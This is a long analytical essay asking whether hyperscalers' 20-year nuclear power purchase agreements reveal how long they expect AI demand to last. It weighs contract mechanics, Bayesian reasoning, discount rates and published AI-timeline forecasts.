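# Long-term power contracts as evidence of how long AI companies expect demand to last

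## What a long power contract is and what it might reveal

Artificial intelligence runs in data centers, which need electricity around the clock. The companies that run the largest ones, such as Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft, are called hyperscalers, and several of them have signed contracts for nuclear power that last 15 to 25 years. These are usually power purchase agreements (PPAs), contracts to buy electricity, or its financial equivalent, from a generator at agreed terms for a set number of years. Microsoft has a 20-year PPA for the output of a closed reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, which the owner is bringing back into service. Meta has a 20-year PPA for an existing nuclear plant in Illinois, according to NGA, the association of US state governors. Other buyers have agreed to take power from unbuilt reactors, and orders for gas turbines extend into the 2030s.

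Many people in the AI industry expect that, well before these contracts end, AI will automate most research or most work and transform the economy, through either fast growth or upheaval. A firm that expected this to happen in 2029 would seem to have little reason to fix its electricity supply for 2046. So either the buyers do not share this expectation, or long contracts are weaker evidence of what buyers expect than they appear to be.

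### The dates

A 20-year contract that starts delivering in 2027 ends in 2047. Most of the prominent forecasts made in 2026 put some form of radical change, or the step just before it, in the contract's first few years.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in September, announced that the company had built an "automated research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The company aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, which is a target rather than a forecast. If it meets that target, about 19 years would remain on the contract. An automated researcher working under human supervision would not mean the economy had already been transformed, and OpenAI warns that bottlenecks will probably hold overall progress below what its usage figures suggest.

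Google is a more informative case because it buys nuclear power itself. Demis Hassabis, the founder of its AI laboratory Google DeepMind, now expects artificial general intelligence (human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities) within two to three years (Kanchwala, *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, 2026).

Early in 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November, in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel expected AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030 and thought 2027 was plausible. In their *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues at the AI Futures Project judge that AI good enough at research to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, if nobody deliberately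 slows development. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028.

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, is at the cautious end, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate that Patel published as *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Erdil gave a 10 to 20 percent chance of a runaway feedback loop in AI research within three years.

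Even Erdil's forecast of 2040 falls 13 years into the contract, with seven years left, so a cautious forecast makes the contract's length less puzzling but doesn't fully explain it. Hassabis and Erdil also work for the same company. They are forecasting different milestones, but their dates are far enough apart that Google may not have a single expectation.

A contract's term starts at first delivery, so a wait before delivery makes it end later. A firm that signs in 2026 for 20 years of power starting in 2035 has contracted for power until 2055.

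### Power, energy and what the buyer pays

Electricity contracts use two units that are easy to mix up. A megawatt (MW) measures power, the rate at which a plant can produce electricity, and 1,000 MW make a gigawatt (GW). A megawatt-hour (MWh) measures energy and equals one megawatt of power sustained for an hour. CLDP's *Understanding Power Purchase Agreements*, a handbook from a commercial-law program of the US Department of Commerce, gives the example of a 10 MW plant, which produces 10 MWh in an hour at full output. That is 10,000 kilowatt-hours, worth $1,000 at 10 cents each.

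Microsoft's contract covers 835 MW. A reactor of that size running continuously would produce about 7.3 million MWh a year, or 146 million over 20 years. OpenAI's Stargate campus in Abilene, Texas, should draw 1.2 GW at its peak, as much as 313,000 median American family homes, according to Works in Progress' *Why American data centers can't plug in* (2026). The reactor could therefore supply about 70 percent of the campus's peak demand.

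In a physical PPA, the buyer receives the electricity, or legal title to it, through the grid or from a plant on its own property. According to *Physical PPA*, a guide from the US Environmental Protection Agency, the buyer pays a set price, often with a built-in yearly increase, over an agreed term, and the seller carries the risks of owning and running the plant. The contract also sets the start date, the delivery schedule, the penalties for delivering too little and the terms on which either side may end it. The buyer and the generator must be in the same power market.

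In a financial PPA, the buyer and the generator exchange only cash. The generator sells its electricity into the wholesale market, and the buyer keeps buying electricity wherever it did before. They agree on a "strike price", and whenever the market price differs from it, one side pays the other the difference, usually once a month (EPA, *Financial PPA*). In an example from the U.S. Department of Energy (2025), the strike price is $55 per MWh. If the market price is $35, the buyer pays the generator $20, and if it is $80, the generator pays the buyer $25, so the generator ends up with $55 either way.

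The buyer also ends up with a fixed price, as long as it is using electricity. If the market price is M and the strike price is S, the buyer pays M for each MWh it consumes and receives M − S under the contract (a negative number when M is below S), so its net cost is M − (M − S) = S. This works only if the buyer consumes about as much as the contract covers, at a price that moves with the generator's market. The obligation under a financial PPA does not depend on the buyer having any use for the power. If the buyer closes its data center in year eight, with 12 years left on the contract, it no longer pays M but the M − S payments continue, so the contract stops hedging its power costs and becomes a bet on the price of electricity.

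A physical buyer's exposure depends on what it owes for power it does not want. Under a take-or-pay clause, the buyer must pay for an agreed quantity whether or not it takes it. Suppose a firm contracts for 100 MWh an hour at $50 per MWh and one day needs only 40. It would pay $5,000 an hour instead of the $2,000 it would owe without the clause, and could recover money only if the contract lets it resell the other 60. Capacity payments have a similar effect. CLDP notes that buyers in many cases pay for megawatts of capacity whether or not they use them, but pay for energy only when they consume it. A 20-year contract that had no such obligation, or that the buyer could exit cheaply, would commit the buyer to much less than its length suggests.

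### Why the generator wants 20 years

The seller has its own strong reasons to want a long contract. Developers of independent power plants have to pay for a plant before it earns anything, and they can rarely put up all the money themselves, so they borrow. Lenders want revenue they can predict for long enough to repay the loan. Hunton's *PPA Second Edition Update*, a later edition of the CLDP handbook, describes lenders who take an active part in negotiating the PPA and who can force the parties to renegotiate it before they agree to lend. The handbook describes the PPA as governing a project for 20 to 30 years.

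Contracts of this kind had long terms well before AI companies wanted reactors. EPA gives 10 to 20 years as the usual length of both physical and financial PPAs. That range is for renewable energy, and the CLDP handbook leaves out nuclear plants as too specialized, so neither source shows what is normal for a reactor. Still, a 20-year term is within the usual range for renewable contracts, though at the top of it. The term is also negotiated, and the seller would have asked for 20 years whatever the buyer believed about AI.

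### Three beliefs that are easy to confuse

A company that signs a long power contract might believe that demand for AI will last, that radical change is far off, or that this particular site will need power. It can hold any one of these beliefs without the other two, but people who read the contracts as forecasts tend to treat all three as one.

A firm that expects AI to automate most research by 2029 may well expect to need more power after that date than before, because its automated researchers would run on chips that use electricity. Works in Progress attributes the whole investment boom to the belief that powerful AI can deliver explosive economic growth, and says this growth would need enormous amounts of electricity. A firm that thinks this way expects demand to last because it expects radical change. Another firm could expect no transformation for decades and a slump in AI spending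 soon. NGA warns that more efficient chips or a weaker market could shrink demand and leave behind plants that nobody needs.

Whether a site will need power is a narrower question, and the answer depends heavily on the grid. Works in Progress argues that the United States lacks grid connections more than electricity. The median new power plant waited less than 20 months for a connection in 2005 and 55 months in 2023. When connections are this scarce, a company may pay well for a reliable supply at one campus without a firm view of how much power the industry will consume in 2040.

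The needs of individual sites also don't add up to a forecast of total demand. In October 2025, data centers were asking to connect 143.5 GW to the main Texas grid, whose record demand from all customers was 85.9 GW. The total is so high partly because developers looking for a good location file requests for the same project in several places. Each request is for a site that might need power, but the total doesn't show how much Texas data centers will use.

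A buyer might sign a long power contract without believing that AI demand will last. NGA points out that electric heating and transport, new factories and population growth should raise electricity use anyway, so the new plants may still pay off in "a more moderate AI future". That is more reassuring for a plant's owner than for a buyer who has agreed to a high fixed price, because the buyer could resell unneeded power only at the market rate.

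### When a contract counts as evidence

A firm's horizon is the period over which it expects its plans and its demand for power to stay relevant. A signed contract is evidence of that horizon only to the extent that a firm expecting gradual progress would be more likely to sign it than a firm expecting radical change. Showing that the contract makes sense for a firm expecting gradual progress is not enough, because it might make just as much sense for one expecting radical change.

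Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief in the light of evidence, makes this exact. Let G stand for "the firm expects gradual progress", R for "the firm expects radical change soon" and C for the signed contract. Then

odds of G against R, given C = (odds before seeing C) × P(C | G) / P(C | R)

where P(C | G) is the probability that a gradualist firm would sign and P(C | R) the probability that a firm expecting radical change would. The fraction is the likelihood ratio.

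Suppose 200 firms are short of electricity, and that 100 are gradualists and 100 expect radical change. A generator offers each of them a 20-year contract. If 80 firms in each group sign, the likelihood ratio is 0.8 / 0.8 = 1, and the chance that a signer is a gradualist is 50 percent, the same as for any firm before the offer. If 80 gradualists sign but only 20 of the firms expecting radical change do, the ratio is 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and the chance rises to 80 percent. The gradualists behave identically in both cases, so the difference in what a signature reveals comes entirely from how many of the other firms sign.

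The ratio can also fall below 1. If firms that expect radical change want more power than other firms do, a long contract is evidence that the buyer expects radical change. When each contract has a ratio of 1, adding more contracts doesn't help, because the combined ratio is still 1. Ten contracts with a ratio of 1.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 6 if they were independent, but contracts that share a buyer, lenders and a climate pledge are far from independent.

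There are only a handful of real buyers, each with a range of dates in mind, and nobody can count how many would have signed under different beliefs. The ratio therefore has to come from judgment about what each provision of a contract would cost a firm that expected radical change. This makes a contract's details more informative than its length. A 20-year contract that the buyer can leave cheaply after five years would suit almost anyone. An obligation to pay in full from 2035 to 2055, with no right to resell the power or end the contract, would be much harder to explain if the firm expected the economy of 2035 to be unrecognizable, unless it also expected that economy to use a lot of electricity.

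## The case that the contracts show firms expecting decades of steady demand

The most natural reading of a 20-year power contract is that the buyer expects to want the power for 20 years. If so, the companies that signed these contracts either reject forecasts of radical change by 2030 or don't believe them strongly enough to plan around them.

Nobody seems to have published a full argument that the contracts show firms expecting decades of steady demand, so the case has to be reconstructed from scattered remarks. In one of these, from Latitude Media's podcast episode *The tension at the heart of the AI-energy nexus*, Stephen Lacey contrasts an AI industry that iterates rapidly with a power system whose investment cycles last decades, and asks what the mismatch means for forecasting and financing. His question is close to the argument, but it is about planning rather than what the buyers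 believe.

### Why a firm expecting upheaval should prefer a short contract

A fixed price benefits the buyer in a given year only if the buyer still needs the power and would have to pay more for it elsewhere. If the buyer in a 20-year contract pays the same amount every year and discounts future money at 8 percent a year, the first five years account for 41 percent of the contract's present cost and the remaining fifteen for 59 percent. A firm that expects everything to change in year five is therefore committing most of the money to a period that, by its own reasoning, it knows very little about.

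Energy prices would be hard to predict after radical change. AI that automates research might find a much cheaper way to make electricity, or it might run on so many chips that electricity becomes very expensive.

Demand could also move elsewhere, and a PPA hedges the price in only one power market. In the interview *Satya Nadella — How Microsoft is preparing for AGI*, co-host Dylan Patel asked Microsoft's chief executive why a data center's location would still matter once AI systems work for hours or days without human contact. Nadella agreed that Microsoft will have to change the layout of its network as usage changes, though laws that keep data inside a country or region limit how far the computing can move.

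Even the buyer might not survive in its present form. Latitude Media's *Three years on, AI's vibes come up against grid realities* (2025) raises the question of whether customers such as OpenAI and Anthropic will exist in a decade. Microsoft and Amazon are much safer, but their plans for 2045 would also be in doubt if AI made a few laboratories dominant or led governments to take over those laboratories.

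A firm facing this much uncertainty should be willing to pay extra for a shorter contract. Suppose it can buy power for 20 years at $70 per MWh, or for five years at a time at $80. Let q be the chance that from year six onward it no longer wants the power and can resell it for only $40. Otherwise it still needs the power, and without the long contract it would have to renew at $80.

The long contract saves $10 per MWh in each of the first five years. After that it saves $10 with probability 1 − q and loses $30 with probability q, which averages out at 10 − 40q. At the same 8 percent discount rate, a dollar a year for the first five years is worth $3.99 today, and a dollar a year for the next fifteen is worth $5.83. So the long contract is the better choice if

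3.99 × 10 + 5.83 × (10 − 40q) > 0

which is true as long as q is below about 0.42.

These prices are invented, and different ones would move the threshold. At these prices, a firm that thought upheaval would more likely than not leave it with unwanted power should pay the extra $10 for the short contract, so signing the long one is evidence against that belief. Signing the long contract is much weaker evidence that the firm expects steady demand, because a firm that saw a 40 percent chance of unwanted power would also sign it.

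Hyperscalers do seem to prefer short contracts when they can get them. According to Latitude Media, they often want five-year terms, while power plants need 20-year financing. Peter Nulsen of the investment firm Generate Capital told a 2025 conference that a financier might count on a customer renewing once, but that counting on two or three renewals is much harder. These comments concern tenancy agreements for data centers, so the comparison with nuclear power isn't exact.

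Companies that usually insist on five-year data center tenancies seem unsure about the 2030s, since a company confident of needing its data centers for decades would have little reason to insist on such short terms. They may have accepted 20 years of nuclear power because they were convinced that demand would last, but their preference for short terms fits better with the explanation that the seller would not offer less.

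Amazon's contract for power from the Susquehanna nuclear plant in Pennsylvania is better evidence that firms expect decades of steady demand. *Beyond the Hype*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment (Pendleton and Schuessler 2026), reports that deliveries build up to the full 1.9 GW by 2032 and that the contract runs until 2042, with options to extend. Those options are worth something to Amazon only if it sees some chance of wanting the power after 2042, but they don't oblige it to buy any.

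### Altman's remark about existing contracts

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made the remark that comes closest to the argument on an investors' podcast with Nadella in October 2025 (BG2's *All things AI w @altcap @sama & @satyanadella* (2025)). The host, Brad Gerstner, suggested that there was almost no chance of a surplus of computing power in the next two to three years. Altman replied that a glut would certainly come at some point, perhaps in two to three years, perhaps in five to six. He said that if very cheap energy soon became available at mass scale, many people would be "extremely burned" by the contracts they had already signed.

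Taken alone, this sentence is about energy technology. A buyer with a fixed price loses out when the market price falls, whatever the cause. Altman did not say that AI would produce the cheap energy, who had signed the contracts, or how long they ran.

In the same answer, Altman said the cost of a given level of AI capability had been falling by a factor of about 40 a year, which is a frightening rate for anyone building infrastructure. He worried that breakthroughs might continue until everyone could run a "personal AGI" on a laptop, which would make the giant data centers look like a mistake. So he saw a tension between long-lived investments and fast technical change, including change in AI itself.

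But Altman was describing a risk that OpenAI itself was taking, betting that demand would grow a great deal as AI got cheaper. He did not infer that the people making these investments must expect slow progress. Earlier that month, in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*, he had called OpenAI's infrastructure spending a "company scale bet". He has also spoken of spending heavily on infrastructure before the revenue arrives, because demand is rising so steeply (Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*). This fits poorly with the steady-demand reading, which predicts that someone who expects rapid change and sees the danger will avoid large commitments.

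OpenAI's computing commitments don't refute the reading that firms expect decades of steady demand. Gerstner put them at $1.4 trillion over the next four or five years, and Altman's willingness to spend that much over so short a period is little evidence of whether he would sign for electricity until 2047. When Stratechery's interviewer asked whether there would be enough electricity for everything OpenAI planned, Altman asked for a few more months before answering.

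### What buyers and sellers say about the 20 years

When companies announce nuclear deals, they explain the contract's length mostly by what the plant needs. Meta (2025) said existing reactors need long-term support, including help with extending their licenses, and presented its contract for the Clinton plant in Illinois as a response to that need. Clinton had been due to close in 2027. With Meta's money, its owner, Constellation, intends to run it until 2047 if federal regulators agree, according to Axios' *Meta goes nuclear to power AI with clean electrons* (2025). The 20-year contract therefore matches the 20-year license extension, and Meta could have accepted that term without having any view about AI in the 2040s.

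Constellation's chief executive, Joe Dominguez, also said that supporting the relicensing and expansion of existing plants does as much good as finding new sources of energy. In the same announcement, which Quartz reported, Meta's head of global energy, Urvi Parekh, looked forward to keeping Clinton running "for years to come". Parekh came closest to linking the deal with a view of AI when she told Axios that clean, reliable energy is necessary for Meta's "AI ambitions". Her statement gives no date, and a company expecting superintelligence in 2028 could have made it as easily as one expecting gradual progress until 2050.

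Meta used similar language in early 2026 for its agreements with the reactor developers TerraPower and Oklo. Pendleton and Schuessler report that Meta described the agreements as providing "business certainty" that would help raise capital for the projects, which is a statement about what developers need from a customer.

No executive appears to have publicly tied the length of a power contract to a forecast about AI, though companies can write such forecasts into contracts. Under the partnership terms discussed on BG2, OpenAI was to pay Microsoft a share of its revenue until 2032 or until a panel of experts confirmed that AGI had arrived, whichever came first. Microsoft had this agreement in 2025 alongside a power contract that it had announced simply as lasting 20 years.

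The contrast is suggestive, but there is another possible explanation. AGI would directly change the value of a share of OpenAI's revenue, while its effect on the value of a megawatt-hour in Pennsylvania is much harder to predict. The full terms of the power contract are also private. A buyer that expected upheaval by 2029 would have no reason to mention it in a press release about a power plant, so the lack of any mention in these announcements is weak evidence either way.

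Pendleton and Schuessler give a simpler motive, the certainty a long contract provides in a market where demand is expected to outstrip supply. Nadella described that shortage on BG2, saying that Microsoft's problem was a lack of buildings with power to plug chips into, rather than a lack of chips. A company short of power has good reason to take a long contract if that is what's on offer, even if it cares mainly about the first few years.

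### Do the signers believe the forecasts?

In its most striking form, the steady-demand reading is a charge of hypocrisy, that AI companies predict a transformed world but buy electricity as if nothing will happen. The charge holds only if the people who sign the contracts share the beliefs of the people who make the forecasts, and they are often different people in different organizations. Parekh buys energy for Meta, while Hassabis, who expects AGI within two to three years, runs a research laboratory at Google. The AI Futures Project forecasts AI but doesn't buy power from reactors. Pendleton and Schuessler don't list OpenAI among the companies that have signed nuclear PPAs, and OpenAI gets much of its computing power from partners such as Microsoft and Oracle.

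Power purchasing is not completely separate from research at these companies. Senior executives presumably have to approve a 20-year commitment to a nuclear plant, and they will have heard what their own researchers expect. But they can approve it as a reasonable purchase across a range of futures without deciding which one will happen.

Nadella is the most useful case, because his company signed the Three Mile Island contract and he has spoken at length about the pace of AI. By Gerstner's account, Nadella had just told Microsoft's investors that nobody was close to AGI and that he did not expect it soon. In the interview with Patel, he pointed out that the Industrial Revolution took about 70 years to produce visible economic growth, and hoped that AI might compress a change of that size into 20 or 25 years. He also said Microsoft had declined to become mainly a host for one AI company because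 what matters is the next 50 years, not the next five.

Microsoft is the best support for this reading. It signed a 20-year contract, which is consistent with Nadella's expectation of a transition lasting decades. But "steady demand" is the wrong description of what he expects, which is an Industrial Revolution squeezed into 25 years. That would be an extraordinary upheaval lasting roughly the whole term of the contract.

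Patel also asked what a hyperscaler should do if it expected in 2040 what Altman expected within three years. Nadella neither accepted nor rejected the date. He said it should treat research computing as an R&D expense and let demand determine the rest, building ahead of demand only with a sensible plan for who will use the capacity.

Microsoft makes much shorter commitments to chips than to power. Nadella said he had slowed some construction partly to avoid being stuck with four or five years of depreciation on a single generation of chips, since later generations need very different power and cooling. A 20-year power contract covers at least four such periods. The two policies are compatible because every generation of chips needs electricity, a point that tends to be left out of the argument from uncertainty.

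A contract is evidence only of what the buyer believed when it signed. Microsoft announced its Three Mile Island contract in September 2024 and Meta announced the Clinton deal in June 2025, but the forecasts of change by 2027 or 2030 described earlier are from 2026. Patel's forecast shortened by years during 2026. Meta's January 2026 agreement with the power company Vistra, which covers 2.6 GW from plants in Ohio and Pennsylvania for 20 years, is therefore a fairer test than Three Mile Island.

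### How much demand has to last

Pendleton and Schuessler argue that technology companies don't share the nuclear industry's long planning horizons, because their products change quickly while nuclear plants need decades of steady operation to recover their costs. Hyperscalers spent $443 billion on data centers in 2025, yet they have mostly chosen to buy power from nuclear plants rather than own them, and have not provided the backing needed to build a fleet of new reactors. One might have expected companies with this much money to go further if they were sure of needing this much power for decades.

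The contracts are also small compared with the demand that forecasters project. By Pendleton and Schuessler's count, all the announced deals together could provide up to 13 GW, including power from reactors that haven't been built. That is about 102 million MWh a year, less than a fifth of the 560 million MWh in their mid-range estimate of growth in US data centers' annual demand by 2035. The industry could use all of the contracted power even if demand grew far less than that, although a single company with a contract in the wrong place might not be able to use its share.

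In *AI CapEx Now Hinges on Deus ex machina*, David Cahn draws the opposite conclusion from the size of the AI build-out. He argues that, with talk of 100 or even 250 GW for data centers, only AGI could justify the investments proposed for the coming decade. If he is right, the total spending suggests that companies expect radical change, or are at least betting on it. But the nuclear deals amount to only 5 to 13 percent of that power, little enough for a company to want it whether or not AGI arrives.

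## The case that the contracts fit an expectation of radical change soon

A firm that expects AI to transform the economy by 2030 could have two different reasons for signing a 20-year power contract. It might expect the transformation to make electricity scarce, so the contract would be most valuable if the firm is right. Or it might accept a long term because the seller wants one, thinking that a bill due in 2045 hardly matters if the world is about to change radically.

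These arguments are hard to reconcile, because the later years are the most valuable part of the contract under the first and nearly irrelevant under the second.

### Would radical change make electricity scarce?

The earlier comparison of a 20-year contract at $70 per MWh with five-year contracts at $80 included a future in which the firm no longer wants the power and resells it at $40, but not one in which power becomes much more expensive. Suppose that in a boom, renewing in year six would cost $140 per MWh. From then on, the long contract saves the firm $70 per MWh in a boom and loses it $30 in a slump.

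A firm that is certain of upheaval and thinks a boom and a slump equally likely expects a long contract to save it (70 − 30) / 2 = $20 per MWh in the later years. A gradualist expects to save only $10. At these invented prices, the firm expecting upheaval has at least as much reason to sign as the gradualist if it puts the chance of a boom at 40 percent or more. Whether uncertainty about the 2030s makes a short contract attractive therefore depends on which way the firm thinks prices will go.

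The most detailed argument that demand would soar is *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (2026) by Damon Binder, a researcher at the grantmaker Coefficient Giving. Binder assumes that AI can do all the cognitive work humans do and can therefore also operate robots. Using US government tables of what each of 402 industries buys from the others, Binder calculates that physical output in an economy without human workers could double roughly every year.

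Getting there would take longer. Investors would outbid everyone else for machinery and construction workers, which would raise the prices of physical goods at first. Electricity generation is already a large industry and needs a lot of capital, so it would take about four years to double and another two to double again.

If this began in 2030, generation would have quadrupled by 2036, when a contract running from 2027 to 2047 would still have 11 years left. By then, in Binder's scenario, machines would be making goods at rapidly falling cost. Those goods would presumably include solar panels and turbines, so a contract price fixed in the 2020s could end up well above the market price. The scenario therefore gives companies good reason to secure power until the mid-2030s, but not much reason to secure it until 2047.

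The shortage would last longer if suppliers couldn't build faster than they do today. According to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why data center growth forecasts are essential to mitigating their impact* (2026), a large gas plant takes about four years to plan, finance and build, and an average overhead transmission line takes more than ten. The most recent US nuclear expansion took nearly two decades. In a boom, a reactor already connected to the grid would be very valuable for as long as those delays lasted.

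Better chips and software, however, reduce the electricity needed for a given amount of AI. *Efficiency vs Demand in AI Electricity* (Kim, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) adds AI computing to a long-range model of energy and the economy, and calculates electricity use by multiplying the amount of computing by the energy needed per unit. If the energy per unit stays constant, US AI data centers in the model use about 420 million MWh a year in 2030 and 830 million in 2050. If efficiency instead doubles every 2.34 years until 2035, demand drops so far that Kim and colleagues consider the result implausible and keep it only as a stress test.

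Income has the largest upward effect on projected electricity demand. The baseline assumes that when incomes rise by 1 percent, demand for AI computing rises by 2.5 percent. Changing the 2.5 to 3.5 raises mid-century electricity demand by about 150 percent, while changing how strongly users respond to price moves it by no more than 5 percent. This supports the idea that an AI boom would need a lot of power, since incomes rise rapidly in a boom. But none of the scenarios includes explosive economic growth, so applying the result to that case means extrapolating far beyond what was modeled.

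So far, AI use has grown much faster than efficiency. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* estimates that AI hardware becomes roughly 40 percent more efficient each year. At that rate efficiency doubles about every two years, a little faster than in the stress test. Yet the power capacity of the largest AI data center has doubled every ten months since mid-2024. The power needed to train a leading model has also been more than doubling every year, and Epoch AI expects the largest training runs of 2030 to draw 4 to 16 GW.

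Radical change would therefore probably raise demand, at least for some years. But those who expect gradual change also expect demand to grow, so that expectation alone doesn't distinguish the two kinds of firm. In the central projection of the International Energy Agency's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, electricity use by data centers worldwide rises from 485 million MWh in 2025 to 950 million in 2030.

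### A boom and a crash

Dwarkesh Patel and Romeo Dean, who works at the AI Futures Project, model two future scenarios in a spreadsheet in *Thoughts on the AI buildout* (2025). They say the scenarios are guesses meant to show what would have to be true in each case. Both scenarios assume that chips keep getting cheaper and more efficient, but slightly more slowly than in the past.

In the explosive scenario, AI investment grows smoothly and then accelerates as automation makes the economy richer, until GDP grows by 30 percent in 2035. In 2036 the leading company adds a gigawatt of capacity every week, the rate Altman has said he wants to reach. AI worldwide then uses twice as much power as the United States generates today.

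If the leading company were adding a gigawatt a week, Microsoft's 835 MW reactor would cover less than six days of its growth, and all the nuclear deals announced so far, up to 13 GW, would cover about three months. Buyers would have no trouble using the power they had contracted for, but whether they had got a good price would depend on how well new supply had kept up with demand.

This scenario fits poorly with the view that long contracts are a bet on change by 2030. The 30 percent growth arrives in 2035, eight years into a contract that starts in 2027, so the boom makes the middle and end of the contract valuable. A firm expecting it would be planning at least ten years ahead.

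In the other scenario, growth in AI investment crashes around 2029 and then settles at 5 percent a year from 2032. A contract running until 2047 would still have 18 years left when growth crashed. Patel and Dean reckon that the GPUs, the specialized chips that make up about 70 percent of spending, are worthless after three years. The buildings and power infrastructure last for decades, although ordinary computing would not need all of them. A company with a power contract would therefore hold one of the few parts of the build-out that others might want, but it could sell the electricity only at the market price, which might be low after a crash. The surplus of buildings and power infrastructure might not last until 2047, since investment growing at 5 percent a year doubles in about 14 years.

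Patel and Dean also explain why a buyer might not haggle much over the price of power. Generation accounts for only about 7 percent of a data center's cost, while each month of delay leaves very expensive chips idle. They therefore think paying twice as much for generation could easily be worthwhile if it came online sooner. A firm willing to pay more for earlier power may also be willing to sign a longer contract.

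They rate natural gas above today's nuclear reactors because reactors take too long to build. Their argument therefore fits a contract with a running plant much better than one with a reactor that is only planned.

They also suggest paying enormous margins for a couple of years to win over suppliers who doubt that AI demand will last. A hyperscaler convinced that everything will change by 2030 could similarly offer the owner of a nuclear plant a very high price for five years, with no commitment after that. The hyperscalers have instead announced 20-year deals, which is some evidence that they don't expect upheaval, unless they think committing to the last 15 years costs them little.

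### Why years 6 to 20 might hardly matter

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish worked out the underlying logic for interest rates in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). People who expect to be far richer in a few years have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then. People who expect AI to kill everyone have no reason to save either. In both cases, people value money today much more than money later, so borrowers have to offer high interest to persuade them to lend.

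The standard formula is the Ramsey rule:

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate (the rate after inflation), ρ is how heavily people discount the future, including for the chance that they will die, g is the growth rate, and σ is how much people want to keep their consumption steady over time. With ρ at 1 percent and σ at 1, growth of 2 percent a year gives a real interest rate of 3 percent, and growth of 30 percent gives 31 percent.

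For a power buyer that discounts at 31 percent, the last 15 years of a 20-year contract with level payments make up about a quarter of its present cost, compared with 59 percent at the 8 percent rate used earlier. The plant's lenders discount at ordinary rates and care a great deal about those years. The buyer can therefore commit to later payments that matter little to it, and in return get a lower price or win the power ahead of a rival. Chow and colleagues similarly advise philanthropists to borrow cheaply now if they believe that AI is close and the market disagrees.

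The bond market does not seem to expect radical change soon. The 30-year US Treasury bond yielded 5.3 percent on November 23, 2026, according to Morningstar's *30-Year Treasury Yield Falls to 5.295%* (2026). That is 0.6 percentage points more than a year earlier, but AI is probably not the reason. Brooks (2026) points out in *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* that long yields hardly moved when AI shares fell in early November, and blames government deficits. PIMCO, an investment manager, studied 43 days of significant model releases since January 2023 and found that long-term yields tended to fall on those days.

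Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) doubts that interest rates are a good guide to AI, because economic growth "is not really one thing". Even if rates are a poor guide, the power contracts depend only on long-term finance being available on ordinary terms, which it is.

The argument's weak point is that it applies the Ramsey rule, which describes how people discount the future, to companies. A listed company borrows at market rates and answers to shareholders who mostly don't expect 30 percent growth. Its finance department normally discounts a power contract at roughly the company's cost of capital, whatever its researchers believe about 2030.

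Microsoft could expect radical change soon and still sign a long contract, because the later payments won't matter much if AI makes the company so rich that a fixed electricity bill is trivial, or if the company no longer exists. At the hypothetical price of $70 per MWh, the reactor's output would cost about $510 million a year, or 0.3 percent of the $175 billion that analysts expect Microsoft to invest in 2026. A company that expected only gradual change could also accept a cost that small.

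The payments would hurt Microsoft most if AI transformed the economy and Microsoft were one of the losers, a case often left out of this argument. Microsoft would then owe the same amount with a smaller business. The Ramsey rule gives the opposite result for anyone in that position, because g is negative and later years weigh more.

### What the investment boom implies

These arguments show how someone who expects radical change soon could sign a 20-year contract, but not that the buyers do expect it. The best quantitative evidence on that is in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (2026), by the finance professor Jessica Wachter and the investor Jonathan Wachter. They work backwards from the companies' spending to calculate how much more productive AI must have become for that spending to make sense.

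Capital spending by Amazon, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was flat at about $150 billion a year in 2022 and 2023, then rose to $226 billion in 2024 and $381 billion in 2025. With forecasts of $755 billion for 2026 and $1,090 billion for 2027, the total from 2024 through 2027 is $2,452 billion.

Next they estimate the value of the equipment the companies owned before the boom. AI equipment lasts about four years, so a quarter of it needs replacing each year. If the $155 billion spent in 2022 was just enough to replace what wore out, the equipment was worth 155 / 0.25 = $620 billion.

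In their model, a firm whose equipment becomes b times as productive wants b times as much of it. It buys the extra equipment in the first year and then replaces a quarter of the larger stock in each of the following three years. As a multiple of the original stock, four years of spending therefore comes to 0.25 for the first year's wear, b − 1 for the expansion, and 3 × 0.25 × b for the later replacements:

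2,452 / 620 = 0.25 + (b − 1) + 0.75b

which gives b ≈ 2.7. If AI-sector productivity had risen by less than that, the companies would be losing money on their last purchases.

Wachter and Wachter then ask what happens if more jumps of the same size follow, assuming a 50 percent chance of one in 2029 and another 50 percent chance in 2030.

| Scenario | Further jumps | Chance | Extra GDP growth by 2030 | AI share of output | Data center capacity |
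|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 0 | 25% | 5 points | 8% | 141 GW |
| Transformative | 1 | 50% | 20 points | 19% | 380 GW |
| Singularity | 2 | 25% | 58 points | 39% | 1,020 GW |

Only the 2.7 figure comes from the companies' spending. That spending supports the moderate scenario, in which AI adds about 0.8 percent a year to GDP, which would be a remarkable contribution from one industry but not radical change. The 20 and 58 points follow from the assumption about further jumps. Wachter and Wachter chose a probability of 50 percent because it expresses the greatest possible uncertainty, and they point to how widely forecasts of AGI vary.

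The capacity figures assume that a gigawatt costs $12.5 billion to build. Wachter and Wachter cite another estimate of up to $40 billion. At that cost, the moderate scenario falls to about 44 GW, which is still more than three times what the announced nuclear deals could supply.

The calculation is seriously limited as evidence about power contracts, though, because it is based on capital spending, most of which goes on equipment that will be obsolete by about 2031. A company that is confident about the next four years can buy that equipment without having an opinion about 2042.

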